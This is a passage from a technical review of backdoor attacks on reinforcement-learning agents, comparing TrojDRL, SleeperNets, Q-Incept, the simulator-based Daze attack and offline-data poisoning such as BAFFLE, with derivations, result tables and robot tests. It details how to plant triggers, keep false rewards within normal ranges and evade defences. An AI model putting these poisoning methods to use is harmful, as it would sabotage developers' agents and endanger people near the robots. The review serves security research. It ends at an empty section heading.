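TrojDRL and BadRL both give the agent a fixed bonus for the target action and a fixed penalty for any other action. *SleeperNets* examines whether this works outside Atari and constructs two tiny games in which it does not.

In one game, the agent starts with a choice. The target action ends the game, while the other action leads to a state called Survive, where the agent earns 1 at every later step. Suppose the trigger is present at the start, the bonus and penalty are $+1$ and $-1$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The two choices are then worth

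$$\text{target action: } 1 \qquad\qquad \text{survive: } -1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = -1 + \frac{0.9}{1-0.9} = 8$$

The agent accepts the penalty because the later rewards outweigh it, and it never learns the backdoor. Under the usual definition of return, this happens whenever $\gamma$ is above 2/3. Rathbun and colleagues give a threshold of 1/2 because the sum in their proof starts one step early, but their argument still holds.

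A larger bonus solves this only if the trigger is rare enough in later steps. If the trigger never reappears, the bonus in this game has to exceed 4.5, or 49.5 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. But when the trigger appears in later steps, the agent can earn the bonus again there and keep surviving, so raising the bonus also makes survival more attractive. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and more than about 2% of later observations have the trigger, no bonus is large enough.

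A large bonus can also spoil the agent's ordinary play. In the other game, the agent can take a short route to the finish, with one stop on the way, or a long route with two. The finish pays 1. An ordinary agent prefers the short route, which is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, to the long one, which is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Now suppose that the trigger appears at each stop with a probability of 0.2, and the agent has learned to collect the bonus of 1 when it does:

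$$\text{short: } 0.9(0.2) + 0.9^2 = 0.99 \qquad\qquad \text{long: } 0.9(0.2) + 0.9^2(0.2) + 0.9^3 = 1.071$$

The agent now takes the long route even when it sees no trigger, because it might encounter one on the way. A poisoning rate of 20% is high, but a larger bonus has the same effect at a lower rate. With a rate of 0.5% and $\gamma = 0.99$, the long route has the higher expected return once the bonus is a little more than twice the reward for finishing.

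Rathbun and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they tested the weak version of TrojDRL in Car Racing, a driving game. Doubling the bonus from 5 to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 18.1% to 73.0%, but the agent's benign return fell from 96.2% of normal to 26.6%. These are averages of only three training runs, whose results varied widely.

### A reward that adapts to what comes next

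The target action loses in the Survive game because of what happens afterwards. Rathbun and colleagues therefore take the future out of the decision. Write $\delta(s)$ for state $s$ with the trigger added, and $V$ for the value of a state under the agent's current policy in the poisoned training. If the agent takes action $a$ in a triggered state and moves to $s'$, the attacker sets the reward to

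$$r = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The agent judges an action by its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Here the value of the next state cancels, leaving 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else.

To find the value of the triggered state, average over the actions the agent might take and the states they might lead to:

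$$V(\delta(s)) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \delta(s))\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[a=a^+] - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big] = \pi(a^+ \mid \delta(s))$$

By the paper's Lemma 1, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action in them (Theorem 1).

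But this creates a new problem. A triggered state is now worth at most 1, while the same state without the trigger might be worth much more. The agent would learn to avoid places where triggers tend to appear, or to seek them out if its ordinary prospects were poor. The attacker therefore also changes the reward for the step before. If that step would ordinarily earn $R$ and lead to $s'$, and the attacker adds the trigger to $s'$, the new reward is

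$$r = R + \gamma V(s') - \gamma V(\delta(s'))$$

When the agent adds the discounted value of the triggered state it has reached, $\gamma V(\delta(s'))$, the last term cancels. This leaves $R + \gamma V(s')$, as if there had been no trigger.

In the Survive game with $\gamma = 0.9$, the Survive state is worth 10. At a triggered start, choosing to survive earns $0 - 0.9 \times 10 = -9$, which offsets the later rewards, so the choice is worth 0. The target action is worth 1, so the agent prefers it. The ordinary start is worth 9, and the triggered start is worth 1 once the agent has learned the backdoor. If an earlier step led to the triggered start, the attacker would add $0.9 \times (9 - 1) = 7.2$ to that step's reward to offset the difference.

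With both changes, every policy has the same value in every ordinary state as in the unpoisoned game (Lemma 2). Because of the correction, the difference between the two values in any ordinary state equals $\gamma$ times an average of the differences in the states that may follow. The largest difference is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, and since $\gamma$ is less than 1, it must be zero. It follows that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the poisoned game if and only if it is optimal in the original game (Theorem 2), so the long route is no longer attractive.

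The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The trigger never occurs in the ordinary game, so no state has two conflicting rewards.
- Each triggered state corresponds to exactly one ordinary state.
- The attacker knows the value of every state under the agent's current policy.
- The trigger changes what the agent observes, but the consequences of each action stay the same.

Rathbun and colleagues expect the attack to still work if the trigger occasionally occurs naturally. The attacker also does not need to work out which ordinary state a triggered one came from, because it saw that state before adding the trigger. It is harder for the attacker to know the values. The theorems also describe only the best policy, which an agent may not find if it rarely tries the target action.

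### Editing an episode after it ends

TrojDRL has to set each reward as soon as the agent acts, before anyone knows how the episode will turn out. SleeperNets, the practical version of the adaptive attack, edits randomly chosen steps after the episode ends. Rathbun and colleagues call TrojDRL's method an inner-loop attack and SleeperNets an outer-loop attack.

Waiting until an episode ends lets the attacker estimate the unknown values. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it, and a finished episode contains one sample of that return. Suppose the agent took the target action at a chosen step and then earned rewards of 0, 1 and 1 before the episode ended. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the attacker estimates the value of the next state as $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$ and sets the reward for the chosen step to $1 - 0.9 \times 1.71 \approx -0.54$. The agent may therefore get a negative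 reward for doing what the attacker wants, but other actions would have earned even less. The estimate from one episode may be too high or too low, but the estimates are right on average.

Waiting also means that the agent never sees the trigger while it plays. The recorded action is the agent's response to the ordinary observation, so the attack depends on the agent sometimes taking the target action in normal play. TrojDRL's agents see the trigger as they play, and can take the target action more often as they learn that it is rewarded.

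### The comparison in six environments

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets in two Atari games and four other environments. In Highway Merge, a car should move left to make room for another joining the road, and the target action is to merge right. In Safety Car, a simulated robot drives to a goal, and the target action is to accelerate. Trade BTC uses past bitcoin prices, and the target action is to bet everything on a fall. In Car Racing, the target action is to turn right.

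The SleeperNets paper compares its attack with TrojDRL-W, the weak version of TrojDRL, and BadRL-M, a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger. All the agents trained with PPO. The paper measures attack success by adding the trigger to every observation from an ordinary episode and calculating how likely the agent is to choose the target action. Benign return is a percentage of what an unpoisoned agent earns, capped at 100%.

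| Environment | Success: SleeperNets | Success: TrojDRL-W | Success: BadRL-M | Benign return: SleeperNets | Benign return: TrojDRL-W | Benign return: BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Trade BTC | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 26.6% | 98.1% |
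| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Atari games were easy targets for TrojDRL-W, which helps explain why nobody had noticed the weakness of fixed rewards. BadRL-M did worst in Highway Merge because it poisons only the states where the target action does the most harm, and Highway Merge has so few such states that BadRL-M poisoned almost nothing.

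The comparison somewhat favors SleeperNets. To give every attack similar access and the same trigger, Rathbun and colleagues did not let TrojDRL force actions or BadRL tailor its trigger. They also report each attack's best result from several settings, and in most environments they tried six settings for SleeperNets but only two for each of the others. Each figure is an average of three training runs. The 96.5% benign return in Safety Car is a rough estimate, because its standard deviation was 25 percentage points.

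Further tests measured how much of the improvement comes from the adaptive reward by changing $\alpha$, which controls how much of the next state's value the attacker subtracts. In Car Racing, SleeperNets succeeded 22–23% of the time with $\alpha = 0$ and 97–100% with $\alpha = 1$, as the theory suggests. In Breakout and Safety Car, it always succeeded with both values.

The results on Highway Merge are less clear. With a bonus of 40, SleeperNets had a success rate of 100% even with $\alpha = 0$, while TrojDRL-W reached 57.2% with the same bonus and poisoning rate. SleeperNets' advantage at this bonus must come from other parts of the method, such as the correction to the preceding step. With a bonus of 10, subtracting the next state's value raised the success rate from about 84% to 99%.

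The attack also needs a minimum amount of poisoning. In Highway Merge, again with $\alpha = 0$, it succeeded 1.1% of the time when 0.1% of steps were poisoned and 95.1% when 0.25% were. Poisoning 5% of steps reduced benign return to 77.4% of normal. The attacker can also monitor the backdoor during training and stop poisoning whenever its success rate is 100%. With this method, very little poisoning was enough in some environments, with overall rates of 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Trade BTC.

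### Access to the training machine

A SleeperNets attacker must break into the computer on which the agent trains. Rathbun and colleagues argue that editing finished episodes takes no more access than editing each step as it happens. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, a later paper by the same researchers and a colleague, describes the access requirement as more demanding, because the attacker often needs malware that can reach the victim's working memory. TrojDRL's weak attacker might need less access, since a tampered environment can return false observations and rewards on its own.

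The attacker must also be able to show the trigger to the trained agent. In Trade BTC, the trigger is an extra yes-or-no value at the end of the observation, so the attacker would have to tamper with the agent's input again to use the backdoor. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that attackers of real robots can change only some of what the agent observes. It presents an attack with printable triggers and tests it on a small wheeled robot.

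### False rewards that stand out

SleeperNets has another weakness, which its inventors acknowledge. The false rewards have to offset everything the agent could earn later, so they can be very large. In the Survive game, ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the attacker needs rewards of $-9$ and $+7.2$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the magnitudes of the false rewards grow without limit.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found the same thing in a real game. Rewards in Q*bert lie between 0 and 1, but the false rewards from TrojDRL and SleeperNets ranged from $-5$ to $+6$. A rule that flags any reward outside the normal range would catch them with no false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which can defeat these attacks even if nobody suspects one. Kiourti and colleagues had tried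 to keep their false rewards within the normal range, which they took to be $-1$ to $+1$. But Q*bert never gives a negative reward, so even $-1$ would fall outside its range.

If the attacker in the Survive game has to keep rewards between 0 and 1, the target action is worth at most 1 and surviving is worth 9. Forcing the agent to take the target action doesn't change these values and only gives the agent more experience of an action that is worth less than surviving.

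### Q-Incept: changing the record of what the agent did

Rathbun and colleagues instead propose Q-Incept, an attack that also falsifies the recorded actions. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps where the agent's action worked out well. At those steps, the attacker adds the trigger to the observation, replaces the recorded action with the target action and sets the reward to the highest seen so far. The agent then learns from a record in which the target action appears to have caused the good outcome.

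Overwriting an action has no consistent effect by itself, as the LavaWorld example showed, so Q-Incept relabels only actions that turned out well. In the Survive game, the attacker finds a step at which the agent chose to survive and records that choice as the target action. With the trigger present, the target action then seems to earn 10 (1 immediately and 9 later), while surviving earns 9 when it is recorded correctly, and all rewards stay within the normal range.

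Q-Incept also poisons steps in which the agent took some other action with a poor outcome. The attacker adds the trigger, leaves the action unchanged and sets the reward to the lowest seen so far. To tell good steps from bad ones, the attacker trains a separate network on the agent's ordinary experience to estimate the return from each action. This network needs time to learn, so poisoning starts only after 4–10% of training.

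Rathbun and colleagues prove that the target action is optimal in every triggered state, and that the attack does not change the best behaviour in states without the trigger. These proofs cover an idealised attack, in which the environment carries out the best available action whenever the agent chooses the target action. Q-Incept can only approximate this by editing records, and its estimates of which actions were best may be wrong.

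They tested the attack in seven environments, with five training runs in each, and limited every attacker to rewards within the range already seen. This time they allowed TrojDRL to force the agent's actions. One of the environments, CAGE-2, simulates defending a computer network, and the target action there is to do nothing.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
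| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The older attacks worked best where the target action harms the agent least. In Breakout, the target action was to stay still, which a player can often do for several steps without harm. In Frogger, it was to move down, which can lose the game at once. We would expect this pattern from the Survive game, since a limited bonus can offset only a small loss. More poisoning did not always help. In Frogger, SleeperNets succeeded 45.9% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but never at 0.3%.

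The limits on rewards seem to have caused most of these failures. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* compared the attacks in the same four Atari games, but gave the attacker full control over rewards. SleeperNets then succeeded every time and TrojDRL succeeded 88–99% of the time, although both were far less reliable in most of the tasks with continuous actions.

Rathbun and colleagues also tried Q-Incept without the relabelling in CAGE-2. Its success rate stayed below 5%, so choosing the right steps and setting extreme rewards was not enough.

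Highway Merge was the hardest environment to attack, even when the attacker poisoned a tenth of all steps. Its rewards are always positive, so the attacker cannot impose a penalty, and merging into another car ends the episode. Training is also short, so the attacker's network has little time to learn which actions are good. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a network trained in advance, the success rate rose to 93.4%, so the main obstacle was probably the original network's poor estimates of which actions are good.

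If an agent keeps a replay buffer of past experience, a poisoned step stored there may become less effective as the agent's policy and the attacker's estimates change. Rathbun and colleagues therefore attacked a DQN agent playing Q*bert by poisoning steps when the software drew them from the buffer, rather than when it stored them. The backdoor worked 92.6% of the time with 0.5% of steps poisoned.

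Q-Incept's false rewards look ordinary, but the attack could be detected in other ways. Its extra network slowed training on the test machine to 730 game steps per second, compared with 1,038 for SleeperNets, and a victim might notice the difference. The attack also changes the recorded actions, so comparing them with an independent log of the agent's play would reveal the edits. Most importantly, Q-Incept needs as much access as SleeperNets, because the attacker still has to read and rewrite the agent's experience while it trains.

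## Daze: a backdoor planted by a simulator

SleeperNets and Q-Incept require an attacker who can break into the training machine and rewrite rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, a paper from February 2026, considers an attacker who instead publishes a simulator for other people to download. Robot developers depend on simulators because an untrained robot makes thousands of mistakes, and making them on real hardware would be slow, expensive and dangerous.

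The widely used simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet take the agent's action, compute the physics and return the next state. The developer's own code then computes the reward. An attacker who controls only the simulator therefore cannot see or change the rewards, which rules out TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept. The attacker also doesn't know the task, since developers might use the same simulator to train both walking robots and delivery robots. But the attacker controls what the agent observes and what its actions do.

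### Random actions as a penalty

Daze relies on random actions being a poor strategy in almost any task. On a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same observation without the trigger, and the agent chooses again. If the agent responds with any other action, the simulator replaces the agent's choices with random actions for several steps. The paper calls the agent "dazed" during these steps, and a second mark in the observations lets the agent distinguish them from ordinary steps.

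For example, suppose a robot is crossing a narrow bridge, so long that we can treat it as endless. It can go left, forward or right. Each step forward earns 1, while left or right sends it over the edge, which earns nothing and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always goes forward has an expected return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The target action is "left", and a robot that ignores the trigger is dazed for two steps. Write $W_n$ for the expected return with $n$ random steps still to come. Each random action has a one-in-three chance of being "forward", so

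$$W_0 = 10, \qquad W_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 0.9 \times 10) \approx 3.33, \qquad W_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 0.9 \times 3.33) \approx 1.33$$

Going forward when the trigger is present is therefore worth only 1.33. Going left wastes one step, after which the robot continues as usual, so it is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The robot learns to go left. Every reward it receives is correct for what happened in the simulator, so a check for false rewards would find nothing. On a real bridge, nothing intercepts the action and the robot drives over the edge. Going left in response to the trigger was always harmless in training, so the robot could not have learned of the danger there.

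When actions are continuous, such as wheel speeds, Daze makes the number of random steps proportional to the distance between the agent's action and the target action. An action slightly closer to the target leads to slightly fewer random steps, so the agent can approach the target gradually.

### What the theorems guarantee

The proofs assume that random action is never part of an optimal policy. More exactly, if a policy does no better than random choice in some state, another policy must beat random choice and have a higher value than the first in every state. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal in the poisoned simulator always takes the target action when the trigger is present (Theorem 1). It is also optimal in the original task whenever the trigger is absent (Theorem 2). The second result follows from the first because an agent that always takes the target action when triggered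 is never dazed and otherwise experiences the ordinary task.

Taken literally, the assumption rules out many ordinary games, though the researchers call it fairly weak. In Pong, for example, once the ball has passed the paddle on the last point, no action makes any difference, so no policy can beat random choice in that state. The researchers acknowledge that tasks can contain such states, but they argue that the attack should still work if a dazed agent may later reach a state where random action does harm, and they support this with experiments.

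The proofs also apply to an idealised attack in which the agent loses nothing by obeying the trigger. In the practical version the agent loses a step, as on the bridge, but this should matter only where random actions do very little harm. As with SleeperNets, the theorems are about the best possible policy, which training may not find.

### Continuous control

The researchers first tested Daze on three standard MuJoCo tasks: Half Cheetah and Hopper, in which simulated figures learn to run and hop, and Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a point. The target action set every control to $-1$, which made the figures fall over or stop moving. The researchers used an extra flag in the observation as the trigger because they wanted to compare attacks, not triggers. An attack counted as successful if every control was within 0.2 of its target.

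For comparison, the researchers adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets by making the false reward depend on the distance between the agent's action and the target. All three attacks showed the trigger in 1% of training steps. The table's figures all come from simulation, including those for Intersection and Waiter, two tasks that the researchers later tried on real robots.

| Task | Success: Daze | Success: SleeperNets | Success: TrojDRL | Benign return: Daze | Benign return: SleeperNets | Benign return: TrojDRL | Return without poisoning |
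|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 1,628 | 1,511 | 604 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 7.5% | 25.6% | 2,322 | 1,932 | 985 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 0.0% | 65.5% | −5.1 | −5.3 | −15.8 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 99.8% | 65.5% | 226.7 | 158.6 | 223.8 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 74.5% | 5.4% | 392.7 | 404.3 | 375.4 | 441.3 |

The older attacks mostly failed on the MuJoCo tasks, even though they could read and change rewards. They may have failed because of how the researchers adapted them rather than because of a basic weakness of false rewards. The paper does not compare Daze with UniDoor, a 2025 attack it cites for its method of measuring success with continuous actions.

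Daze also interferes with more than the stated 1% of training. Dazed steps made up a further 0.2% of training in Reacher, 2.0% in Half Cheetah and 2.3% in Intersection. According to the researchers, showing the trigger more often did not improve the older attacks and often lowered their benign return.

The length of the penalty matters more than the number of triggers. In Hopper, the shortest penalty tested gave success rates of 25–40%, while a penalty eight times as long gave 86–94%. With a penalty of intermediate length, raising the share of triggered steps from 0.5% to 2% reduced the success rate from 89% to 55%.

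Daze was even more effective against TD3, a training method that uses stored experience and learns the value of each action. Its success rates were at least 99.5% on all three MuJoCo tasks. The researchers suggest this is because TD3 learns directly that dazed states lead to poor returns, whereas PPO, which produced the results in the table, infers this from noisier evidence.

In Intersection, SleeperNets had a higher success rate than Daze, but its average benign return was 158.6, compared with 238.4 for unpoisoned agents. The paper concludes that a victim would easily detect the attack. However, the SleeperNets return has a standard deviation of 137.7, compared with 2.1 without poisoning. Such a large spread could come from several nearly normal runs and one that failed badly. A victim would probably discard the failed agent but might accept any of the others.

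### The Atari comparison

Daze had less of an advantage in Atari games, where the older attacks worked well. With the trigger in 0.3% of steps, it succeeded 99.3% of the time in Q\*bert, 99.9% in Frogger, 99.4% in Pacman and 97.6% in Breakout. Q-Incept, which had full access to the rewards, succeeded at least 99.2% of the time in each game.

Daze made an Atari agent play randomly for eight steps if it ignored the trigger. These steps made up at most 0.23% of training, which implies that the agents soon learned to obey. Daze also worked against DQN agents, but less consistently. Its success rate was 96.5% in Q\*bert and 74.1% in Breakout. The Breakout rate rose to 90.1% when the trigger appeared in 1% of steps.

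The paper reports that Daze greatly outperformed the older attacks on benign return, and suggests that occasional random actions may make an agent more robust. The evidence for this is weak. In Breakout, agents poisoned by TrojDRL or SleeperNets scored higher than those poisoned by Daze, and most of the other differences are no larger than the variation within each attack's results.

### Tests on real robots

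The researchers then copied two agents trained in PyBullet onto real robots. In Intersection, a small wheeled TurtleBot2 must let another robot pass before crossing. In Waiter, a larger Fetch robot carries a red ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both agents received low-resolution images from a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling in front of the robot. During training, the simulator varied the shape's size and position so that the agents would also respond to the real object.

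The robots completed their tasks in the filmed runs without the foam. With the foam in view, the TurtleBot began to stop for the other robot, then drove on and hit it. The Fetch turned sharply left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

These tests show that a backdoor can carry over from a simulator to a real robot, but not how reliably. The paper gives no success rate for them, and its plots of the robots' speeds come from two runs per task. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers made the simulated and real rooms nearly identical in size and surrounded both with flat walls.

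They also knew what each robot was supposed to do. In both tasks, the target action set the two controls to their maximum. In Intersection, the controls are the speeds of the left and right wheels, so the robot accelerates. In Waiter, they are forward speed and turning speed, so the robot also spins. Someone who publishes a general-purpose simulator would have to choose a target action without knowing what it will make each customer's robot do.

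*Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, January 2026) has better measurements of physical attacks. The researchers trained a TurtleBot3 to drive around obstacles to a goal. Their trigger was a printed patch on the floor, and the target behaviour was to turn left, turn right, drive straight at the obstacle or stop. With 5% of training steps poisoned, the real robot carried out the target behaviour in 83.5% of trials with the patch. Without the patch, it reached the goal 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for an unpoisoned robot.

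The older attacks did much worse on the same robot, with success rates of 57.0% for BadRL, 34.5% for TrojDRL and 21.3% for SleeperNets. One reason is that a control program limits the robot's speed, smooths its movements and tries to prevent collisions, so it can weaken or block a harmful command from the policy. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* does not measure how much such safeguards would weaken Daze. A printed patch also looks different depending on the angle and light, so Huang and colleagues trained on many versions of the patch from an image generator. With a single fixed patch, the success rate fell to 43.4%.

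However, the attack needs more access than a simulator provides. The paper describes an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data, but its training procedure also adds an objective that pushes the policy directly towards the target action. Adding that objective requires control of the victim's training code.

### Claims to be first

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* calls its robot tests the first, to the researchers' knowledge, in which a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent caused harmful behaviour on real hardware. Huang and colleagues' paper appeared a month earlier. Neither paper cites the other, so the two groups probably worked independently. The dates do not show which group ran its tests first.

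The claim also applies only to reinforcement learning. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier physical attack called TrojanRobot, which works through a robot's vision-language model. A later paper, *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (September 2026), altered five recorded training episodes and used common workplace objects as triggers. An industrial arm then dropped the item it was lifting in up to 10 of 10 trials.

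The researchers also call Daze "the first and only reward-free backdoor attack" on deep reinforcement learning agents. That is hard to reconcile with *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, May 2025), which had already shown how to plant backdoors without access to the victim's rewards, observations or policy. In that attack, the victim trains against an opponent downloaded from someone else. As a trigger, the opponent occasionally stands still for four steps. If the victim then carries out the target sequence of actions, the opponent starts losing on purpose, so the victim earns genuine rewards for those actions.

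When the trigger had a 3% chance of starting during training, this attack succeeded 31% to 91% of the time, depending on the game, the training method and the network. It worked best on networks with a longer memory, probably because the reward arrives some time after the target actions. The opponent keeps track of its own score, which in a competitive game roughly indicates how the victim is doing. Daze needs no such information and also works in tasks with only one agent.

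### Detecting a malicious simulator

Daze's interference can look like domain randomisation, a standard technique in robotics. Developers vary the images, the physics and even the agent's actions during training so that the policy will work in an imperfect real world. For example, the researchers' depth camera sometimes returned blank patches near bright objects, and a benign simulator might well imitate that fault. An occasional odd shape or a few random movements would not seem suspicious among such effects. Developers may also run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, which is too many to watch.

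Ordinary randomisation, however, should not depend on how the agent responds to a particular image, whereas Daze takes control only after the agent has seen the trigger and failed to take the target action. A defender could search the training logs for this dependence, but the researchers expect that to be difficult without many false alarms, and nobody has yet published a detector for Daze. The practical version may leave another clue, because the simulator returns the same state without advancing when the agent responds to the trigger with the target action. A moving robot would then appear to freeze for one step.

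Some existing defences compare an agent's observations with clean data. They include BIRD, which tries to detect and remove backdoors, and state sanitisation, which filters what the agent observes. A victim whose only simulator is malicious can't get clean data from it. The paper calls such data infeasible to obtain. That seems too strong, because a developer who owns the real robot can record some trigger-free experience, and another simulator might supply more. But this data will also differ from the training data for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Clean data may not be enough anyway, since Rathbun and colleagues had already evaded both defences with other triggers. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) also evaded two leading defences in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, using a backdoor that needs no access to training data.

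As an immediate precaution, the researchers recommend simulators whose code the developer can read, either open-source or built in-house. A reviewer could look for code that replaces the agent's action or makes the next state depend on whether the agent chose a particular action. Such a review is less certain to work in a large program with many legitimate randomisation options, because the attack might look like one of them. Reading the source helps only if the program that runs was built from it. A developer who downloads a ready-made package or rents a simulator from a cloud provider would have to verify that separately.

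## BAFFLE and BackdooRL: agents that train on recorded experience

An offline agent learns from a table of recorded experience, which developers often download from someone else. Each row holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. A contributor can alter these rows before training starts, whereas an online agent has no dataset to edit at that point.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attack of this kind, which has no trigger and changes only the rewards. The agent under attack uses the recorded data to estimate where each action leads and what reward it brings, then works out the best policy. The paper proves that if the data include every action in every state, an attacker can always find false rewards that make this agent learn any policy the attacker chooses.

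### How BAFFLE alters a record

*BAFFLE* (2022) added a trigger. Its attacker can edit the table but has no access to the environment or the victim's training. The attacker only wants the agent to do badly when the trigger appears, so there is no single target action.

The hardest part is finding harmful actions. Adding the trigger to records of good actions and lowering their rewards would discourage those actions without teaching the agent a harmful one. The table may also contain few harmful actions to copy, since it usually comes from a fairly competent policy. The attacker therefore trains a "weak agent" on the same table, using an ordinary offline algorithm with its goal reversed to minimise return. In the Hopper task, the weak agent's return was 252, compared with 3,559 for the best normal agent.

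The attacker then picks records at random, adds the trigger to the observation, replaces the action with the weak agent's choice and assigns a high reward. Here is a schematic record from a driving task, with invented rewards:

| Field | Original record | Poisoned record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The road ahead | The same road with the trigger |
| Action | Follow the lane | Leave the lane |
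| Reward | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Next observation | Car in its lane | Car in its lane |

The published procedure has no step that changes the next observation. This helps the attacker, because the poisoned record still shows the agent in its lane after an action that would take it out. If being in the lane is worth 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, following the lane is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.0$, and leaving it appears to be worth $0.8 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.3$. In the Survive game, a fixed bonus failed because the target action made the agent lose later rewards, but here that loss doesn't appear in the record.

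### What the attack achieved

The researchers poisoned 10% of the records in four public datasets and used nine offline algorithms to train agents on each. Three of the tasks involve simulated robots, and the trigger was a particular set of velocity readings. In the fourth, Carla-Lane, a simulated car has to stay in its lane, and the trigger was a small patch in the camera image. The false reward was higher than 75% of the rewards in the dataset. They avoided more extreme values because these might look suspicious.

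BAFFLE measures the damage on a scale where 0% is the agent's return without the trigger and 100% is the weak agent's return. The table shows averages over the nine algorithms.

| Task | Records in the dataset | Loss from poisoning, without the trigger | Loss when the trigger appears for 20 steps | Change in triggered performance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 9.6% | 63.2% | +3.4% |
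| Half-Cheetah | 1 million | 0.3% | 53.9% | +8.1% |
| Walker2D | 1 million | 3.0% | 64.7% | −0.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 100,000 | 0.7% | 47.4% | +1.2% |

In the robot tasks, 20 steps are 2% of an episode. Spreading the same number of triggered steps evenly through the episode reduced the loss to between 13% and 28%, presumably because the robot could recover from a single bad action. The trigger itself did little harm to clean agents, which lost 3.3% on average when it appeared at every 20th step, while poisoned agents lost 27.4%.

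The paper concludes that none of the nine algorithms was immune. On average, agents trained with each algorithm lost between 44% and 65% of their return, but individual results varied much more. In Carla-Lane, the trigger reduced the return of an agent trained with IQL, one of the nine, only from 420 to 379. Some agents earned low returns even without the trigger, such as one in Hopper that earned 496 without it and 497 with it.

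The researchers fine-tuned the agents on the clean records that the poisoned ones had replaced, training for a tenth as long as before. This barely weakened the backdoor, perhaps because the clean records gave the agents little reason to change their response to the trigger.

Deleting data can activate a backdoor. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contributor who uploads poisoned records along with others that pair the same trigger with good actions, so that the two batches largely cancel each other out. The contributor later asks the provider to delete the second batch, as privacy rules may allow. In six tests, the trigger reduced returns by an average of 10% before the deletion and 33% after the provider retrained the agent. The attack works only if the provider lets contributors choose which batches to delete.

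### What still differs from poisoning images

A classifier's label stays the same throughout training. An offline agent that learns values has no such label. For each record, it adjusts $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The second term comes from the agent's own estimates, so the target changes as those estimates change. This term also links the records to one another, so one false reward can change the best action somewhere else.

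Ma and colleagues use a game with two states, A and B, in which staying put earns 1 and moving to the other state earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 10. Now suppose an attacker changes one reward, so that moving from A to B pays 5. The agent can now earn 5 on every second step by going back and forth. Starting from B, this is worth

$$\frac{0.9 \times 5}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 23.7,$$

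so the agent should leave B, although neither of the records for B has changed. Relabelling one photograph doesn't change the correct label of another.

Offline algorithms also tend to avoid actions that are rare in the data. An offline agent cannot try an action to check its estimated value, so it may greatly overestimate the value of an unfamiliar one. CQL therefore lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, BCQ chooses among actions similar to the recorded ones, and IQL avoids evaluating actions that the data do not contain. A harmful action unlike anything else in the data may have little effect on the trained agent, even if the attacker gives it a high reward.

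This caution gave limited protection against BAFFLE. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, CQL agents lost 49.5% on average and IQL agents 53.0%, compared with 59.9% for agents that copied the recorded actions. One likely reason is that the harmful actions are not rare in records that contain the trigger.

### CS-GBA: fewer records, chosen more carefully

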